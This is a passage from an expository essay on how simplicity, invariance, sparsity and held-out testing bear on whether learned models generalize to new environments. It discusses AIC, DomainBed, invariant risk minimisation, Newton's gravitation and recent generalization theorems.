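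A model that leaves x out has an expected squared error at a new hospital of 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26, not counting noise. A model that includes x uses the average strength at the m hospitals in the data, and its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/m. The 0.25 arises because the new hospital differs from the true average, and the 0.25/m because the m hospitals give only an estimate of that average.

| Hospitals in the data | Error with x | Error without x |
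|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| 25 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.260 |

With data from fewer than 25 hospitals, the simpler model predicts better at a new hospital, even though it is false. Ordinary AIC would not show this because it is based on the number of readings rather than the number of hospitals. Given 10,000 readings from five hospitals and a noise variance of 1, AIC would select the model with x about 95% of the time.

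So simplicity can have a role beyond the training environments, for the reason Forster and Sober gave. That reason applies to effects whose average is small compared with how much they vary between environments.

One can estimate the error without knowing the average or the variation in advance by using leave-one-out cross-validation and leaving out a whole hospital at a time instead of a single reading. With five hospitals, though, the estimate is based on five numbers from overlapping training sets, so the model with the lowest estimated error will often be the wrong one.

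### Testing in a chosen design

Psychologists have a related method that doesn't draw the new conditions at random. Busemeyer and Wang developed it in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (2000) from a suggestion Mosier made in 1951. Researchers divide the experimental conditions into two designs and fit every model to the first. They check that the data determine each model's parameters precisely and that the models make clearly different predictions for the second design. If either check fails, they divide the conditions again. Once both checks pass, they score the predictions on the second design without refitting the models and choose the model with the smallest error.

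One of their demonstrations simulates people choosing between two gambles. They fitted three models to 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, then scored them on 12 with large payoffs. In the simulation, as in real experiments, choices became less consistent when the outcomes varied widely. Only one of the models had a term for this effect. Lower scores in the table are better.

| Model | Parameters | AIC score on the first design | Misfit on the second design |
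|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without the term | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Flexible, without the term | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| With the term | 2 | 177 | 272 |

AIC chose the flexible model, which did worst on large payoffs. The simplest model beat it there by a factor of more than ten, but did far worse than the model with the right term. In another demonstration, a cubic fitted to purchases of low- and medium-value products turned downwards for high-value ones, while a straight line predicted purchase probabilities above 1. An S-shaped curve with two parameters did better than either.

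Busemeyer and Wang designed both simulations so that one candidate model had the right general shape. The results therefore show that AIC can choose badly for new conditions, but not how often it does. Their own selection method has no penalty for parameters, so simplicity affects the choice only by affecting the predictions.

Testing models on a new experimental design has an advantage over cross-validation when the sample is very large. Two random halves of such a sample are nearly identical, so testing on the second half adds little to the fit on the first, whereas a new design still separates the models. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* applied this test to eight models of learning, estimating each participant's parameters on one gambling task and using them to predict the same person's choices on another.

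Busemeyer and Wang assume that the parameters keep the same values in both designs. They also think that conditions chosen by a skilled researcher will usually reveal more than a random split. That is plausible, but Hoeffding's margin does not apply to chosen conditions, because it covers only environments drawn at random. Passing a hard test is evidence that a model can handle that kind of difficulty, but we need further knowledge to say whether deployment will present the same kind.

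### What DomainBed found

By 2020, researchers had proposed many training methods meant to help networks work in new environments. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared more than a dozen of them in DomainBed, a test bed of seven image collections, each divided into a few environments, such as visual styles or camera locations. They left one environment at a time out of training. Ordinary training on the pooled data, with carefully chosen settings, did about as well as the best special methods, none of which beat it by more than about one point on average.

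Part of the explanation was that a method can look good if its inventors choose its settings using the environment they were supposed to hold out for testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

The networks tested are now old, but the warning about settings still holds. The ranking is harder to interpret because most of the collections had only four environments, for which Hoeffding's margin is 68 points. And if Salaudeen and colleagues are right that most of the leading test sets lack the harmful kind of shift, a tie on those sets is weak evidence about which method would cope with a spurious feature.

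### Relations that stay the same

Another approach compares the training environments instead of pooling them. Suppose two sites supply equal numbers of bird photographs, and each kind of bird is equally common at both. A rule based on the bird's shape is right 90% of the time at each site.

| Rule | Site A | Site B | Both together | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 10% |
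| Bird's shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On the pooled photographs, the background is the better guide. But its reliability changes between the sites, which suggests that it may change again. Write φ(x) for the features that a predictor uses. The condition for preferring the shape is that the relation of label to features is the same at both sites:

P_A(y | φ(x)) = P_B(y | φ(x))

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this condition into a method called invariant causal prediction. It tests whether the condition holds for each set of input variables, then keeps the variables common to all the sets that pass. The method relies on the fact that a variable's direct causes predict it in the same way in every environment, as long as the environments don't differ in how those causes act on it. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation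 for networks, where nobody has a list of suitable variables. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

The condition can fail for good features. If only 10% of the birds at a third site are water birds, only half of the birds that look like water birds actually are, compared with 90% at the first two sites. Shape would then fail the condition, even though each kind of bird looks the same at all three sites.

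Unreliable clues can also be stable across the training sites. If the background had been right 95% of the time at both sites, comparing the sites would have given no reason to distrust it. Changes in unstable clues can also cancel out. Suppose one clue's strength falls from 1.0 at site A to 0.5 at site B, while another's rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Their combined strength is 1.5 at both sites, so the sum looks stable, but both clues might reverse at a third site. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2020 that, in a linear setting, invariant risk minimisation needs more training environments than there are spurious features. The method was also among those in DomainBed that showed no clear advantage over ordinary training.

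None of this depends on simplicity. A rule that gives every photograph the same label uses no features and meets the condition perfectly at the first two sites, so one must also require accuracy. The method also selects the bird's shape over the background, even though the background is simpler.

### One constant, measured many times

Forster and Sober gave their own argument about data from several sources. If you take readings from two pots, you can fit one straight line to all of them or a separate line to each pot. Two lines have two extra parameters, so with a noise variance of 1, they score better on AIC only if they lower the sum of squared errors by more than 4. Otherwise the unified model, which uses a single line, has the higher estimated accuracy, because each pot's readings help to estimate the line for the other.

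This estimate is for new readings from the same two pots. The single line also gives a prediction for a third pot, which the separate lines don't. AIC doesn't measure this advantage of unification, and we can't use AIC to judge whether the prediction will be right.

Forster later put more weight on whether separate sets of data agree. For example, you can fit a line to each pot's data separately and compare the slopes. In 2006 he argued that such agreement is evidence beyond the likelihoods, and connected it with the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's idea of the consilience of inductions.

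Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, use Newton to argue that empirical success is more than predictive accuracy. Kepler's law is that a planet's period in years equals its distance from the Sun in astronomical units (the Earth's distance from the Sun) to the power 3/2. The law is off by about 0.4% for Saturn's period. A quartic curve, with five parameters, can come closer to the actual periods of the six planets known to Newton. It would therefore predict new measurements of those planets better, and AIC would choose it given enough data. But it would be worse at predicting the period of a planet at some distance between theirs.

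Newton used the same data to measure the force. A planet at distance R with period T accelerates towards the Sun at a rate of

4π²R/T²

Since Kepler's law makes T² proportional to R³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/R². There is also a separate way to measure the exponent. If the long axis of an orbit turns by p degrees in each revolution, the exponent is

(360/(360 + p))² − 3

An axis that does not turn gives exactly −2, and one that turns by one degree gives −2.006. The planets' axes hardly turn, so this measurement agrees with the first.

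Each planet also gives an estimate of how strongly the Sun would attract a body at any chosen distance. Myrvold and Harper calculate this for 7 astronomical units, between Jupiter and Saturn, where there is no planet. The estimates are 0.8060 from Mercury, 0.8055 from Venus, 0.8057 from Earth, 0.8060 from Mars, 0.8069 from Jupiter and 0.8120 from Saturn. These estimates differ by less than 1%.

The philosopher Howard Stein asked what in this evidence counts against a force that obeys the inverse-square law at the distances the six planets cover but behaves quite differently in the gaps between them. AIC can't favor Newton's law over this rival, because both hypotheses fit the data equally well. Myrvold and Harper answer that accepting the rival means giving up Newton's agreeing measurements, with nothing as good to replace them. They think astronomers were entitled to dismiss it even before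 Halley's comet returned in 1759. The comet travels from 0.58 to about 35 astronomical units from the Sun, so it crosses the gaps, and it returned as Alexis Clairaut had predicted from Newton's law.

Justifying the extrapolation depends on a causal assumption. One could keep Newton's constant and add a bump in the force at distances between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, and the six planets' estimates of the constant would agree just as well as before. Myrvold and Harper say that the warrant for extrapolating is the conviction that one is measuring a causally relevant quantity. Because the law has one constant, data from the first planet determine its value, and data from each of the other five could have conflicted with it. The law's simplicity therefore contributes to the test, but the reason to apply the constant between the orbits comes from physics.

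A network's weights are more like the coefficients of the quartic. They don't measure anything in particular, and two networks can compute the same function with different weights. So an engineer looking for agreement between hospitals would have to compare predictions rather than weights.

### Theorems that start from simplicity

Several recent theorems connect simplicity directly with accuracy on shifted data. They differ in what they assume about the shift and about the truth.

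In Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a simple rule is a sparse one, which depends on only a few of the available features. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of n features, and so does every rule under consideration. With enough training examples, every such rule that fits them all will have an error of at most ε. The number needed grows in proportion to

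(d + k log n)/ε

apart from a further logarithmic factor, where d is the capacity of the rules that use a given set of k features. The error limit also holds on any new distribution in which the features that either the learned rule or the true rule uses occur in the same combinations, equally often. Everything else may change. The proof is short: neither rule looks at the other features, so changing them can't affect how often the two rules disagree.

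A learned rule can fail under distribution shift even if the features in the true rule keep their distribution. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog. A network could learn to name the animal correctly when that pixel is red and to swap the names when it isn't. It would fit the training data perfectly and mislabel every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. Sparsity counts against this rule because the rule uses an extra feature.

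For the bird photographs, the theorem shows why simplicity wasn't enough. A rule based on the background may be very sparse, but the background and the bird would then have to match jointly between training and test, and the frequencies of their combinations changed. A second version of the theorem allows imperfect overlap but requires more data. Water birds on land are about 21 times as common in the balanced set as in training, so this version would require about 21 times as many examples. If the training photographs include no mismatched birds, the theorem gives no guarantee.

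Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on census data from 2024. They trained a linear classifier on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights set many of them to exactly zero, and weakening the penalty let the classifier use more features. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the two classes.

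| Features used | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The classifiers with 102 and 702 features are almost equally good in California, but in Texas the sparser one is better by 9.5 points. Here simplicity gives useful information that the held-out score does not. But someone who chose the best score in California would have picked 449 features and lost only 0.6 points in Texas.

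The number of features isn't the whole explanation either. The count rose only from 701 to 702 between the two weakest penalties, while accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%, so larger weights must have caused some of the drop. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association because they couldn't check whether the theorem's condition held.

Their theorem covers all sparse rules at once, which fits the view of Sterkenburg and colleagues that guarantees apply to families of functions and not to single simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about bounds based on the size of a trained network's weights, whose proofs treat all the functions with weights of that size as a family.

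*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies much more heavily on simplicity. It extends the 2023 theorem on maximum likelihood under covariate shift to models with many best settings, which all fit the training source equally well but differ elsewhere. It assumes that the relation between input and output stays the same, that the model family contains this relation, and that the true setting is the simplest of the best ones, under a measure chosen in advance. A learner that adds a penalty for complexity then finds the true setting. If every rival is more complex by at least a fixed amount, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If some rivals are almost as simple, it shrinks more slowly, at a rate that depends on how similar their predictions are.

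Ge and colleagues motivate the third assumption with an experiment. An image generator learned to draw circles that varied in size, colour and background. It saw four of the eight combinations and could then draw the other four. In a simplified version, a small network learned to copy three numbers, again from examples in four of eight regions. They then trained about a hundred other networks to copy correctly in those four regions and do something else in the rest. All the networks that failed to copy in the new regions had larger weights.

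But copying is about as simple as a rule can be, so the experiment used a case in which the assumption holds. In the images that joined a digit to a vehicle, the simplest rule used the digit, so the assumption is false for someone who wants to recognise vehicles. Whether the assumption holds can even depend on the units. Recording a time in hours instead of half-hours can change which perfect fit has the smallest weights, so the same true rule can satisfy the assumption in one unit and violate it in the other.

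Another theorem concerns inputs longer than those in training. Suppose a learner sees every input up to some length, with correct labels, and picks the simplest function that fits. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that if any method can generalize from short inputs to all longer ones for a given class of functions, with a computable bound on the training length needed, then this learner can too. It also notes that finding the simplest function is computationally intractable in general.

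Whether a simplicity bias favours a rule that holds beyond the training distribution can depend on the length of the training inputs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising strings of zeros followed by equally many ones. If the training strings have at most four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and listing those two may be simpler than stating the rule, but the list fails on every longer string that qualifies. If training includes all strings of up to 1,000 digits, the list would need 500 entries, and the rule would be far shorter.

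Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem in which simplicity guarantees a failure. They compare two ways a language model can solve a multi-step problem. In the first, the model writes all its steps in a single growing text and can read all of it. In the second, it starts a separate text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. On new problems from the same source as the training problems, the theoretical guarantees for the two methods differ by only a constant factor.

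Suppose the first model learns a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then the rule must answer at least one training subproblem correctly in its original context but differently when given that subproblem alone. Otherwise, the same rule would still fit when applied to the subproblems alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

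They trained both kinds of model on arithmetic expressions and tested them on longer computations.

| Length, relative to the training limit | Reads everything | Reads only the subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

These results don't prove that the first model used a shortcut, because its texts were also longer than any in its training data, and length alone could cause errors. The second model's subproblems mostly had familiar lengths, and its accuracy fell when the subproblems became longer too. The guarantee for a model like this covers only subproblems it has already learned to solve. It also depends on someone knowing which part of the text matters, just as an engineer would have to know that the bird matters before cropping out the background.

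### What each route requires

Density-ratio weighting, discussed earlier, requires knowing how common each kind of input will be. The other routes require different knowledge.

| Route | What someone must know about deployment | What simplicity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at randomly drawn environments | It belongs to the same pool as the tested environments | A reason to leave out small, variable effects |
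| Tests in a chosen design | The parameters keep their values there | Nothing beyond its effect on the score |
| Invariance | The relation that held across the training environments also holds there | Nothing directly |
| Agreeing measurements | The same cause operates there | More chances for the data to contradict the law |
| Sparsity | The features in the learned and true rules occur in similar combinations | Fewer features that have to match |
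| Simplest fitting rule | The true rule is the simplest one that fits | The choice between rules that fit equally well |
| Reading only the subproblem | Which part of the input matters, and that its subproblems are familiar | Nothing, and it can favour a shortcut |

Unlabelled data from deployment can help check the condition for sparsity. An engineer can compare how often the features in the learned rule occur together in training and in deployment, and a large difference suggests that the condition may not hold. But the condition also covers the features in the true rule, which the engineer doesn't know. Checking the others requires labelled examples from deployment or knowledge of how the data arise.
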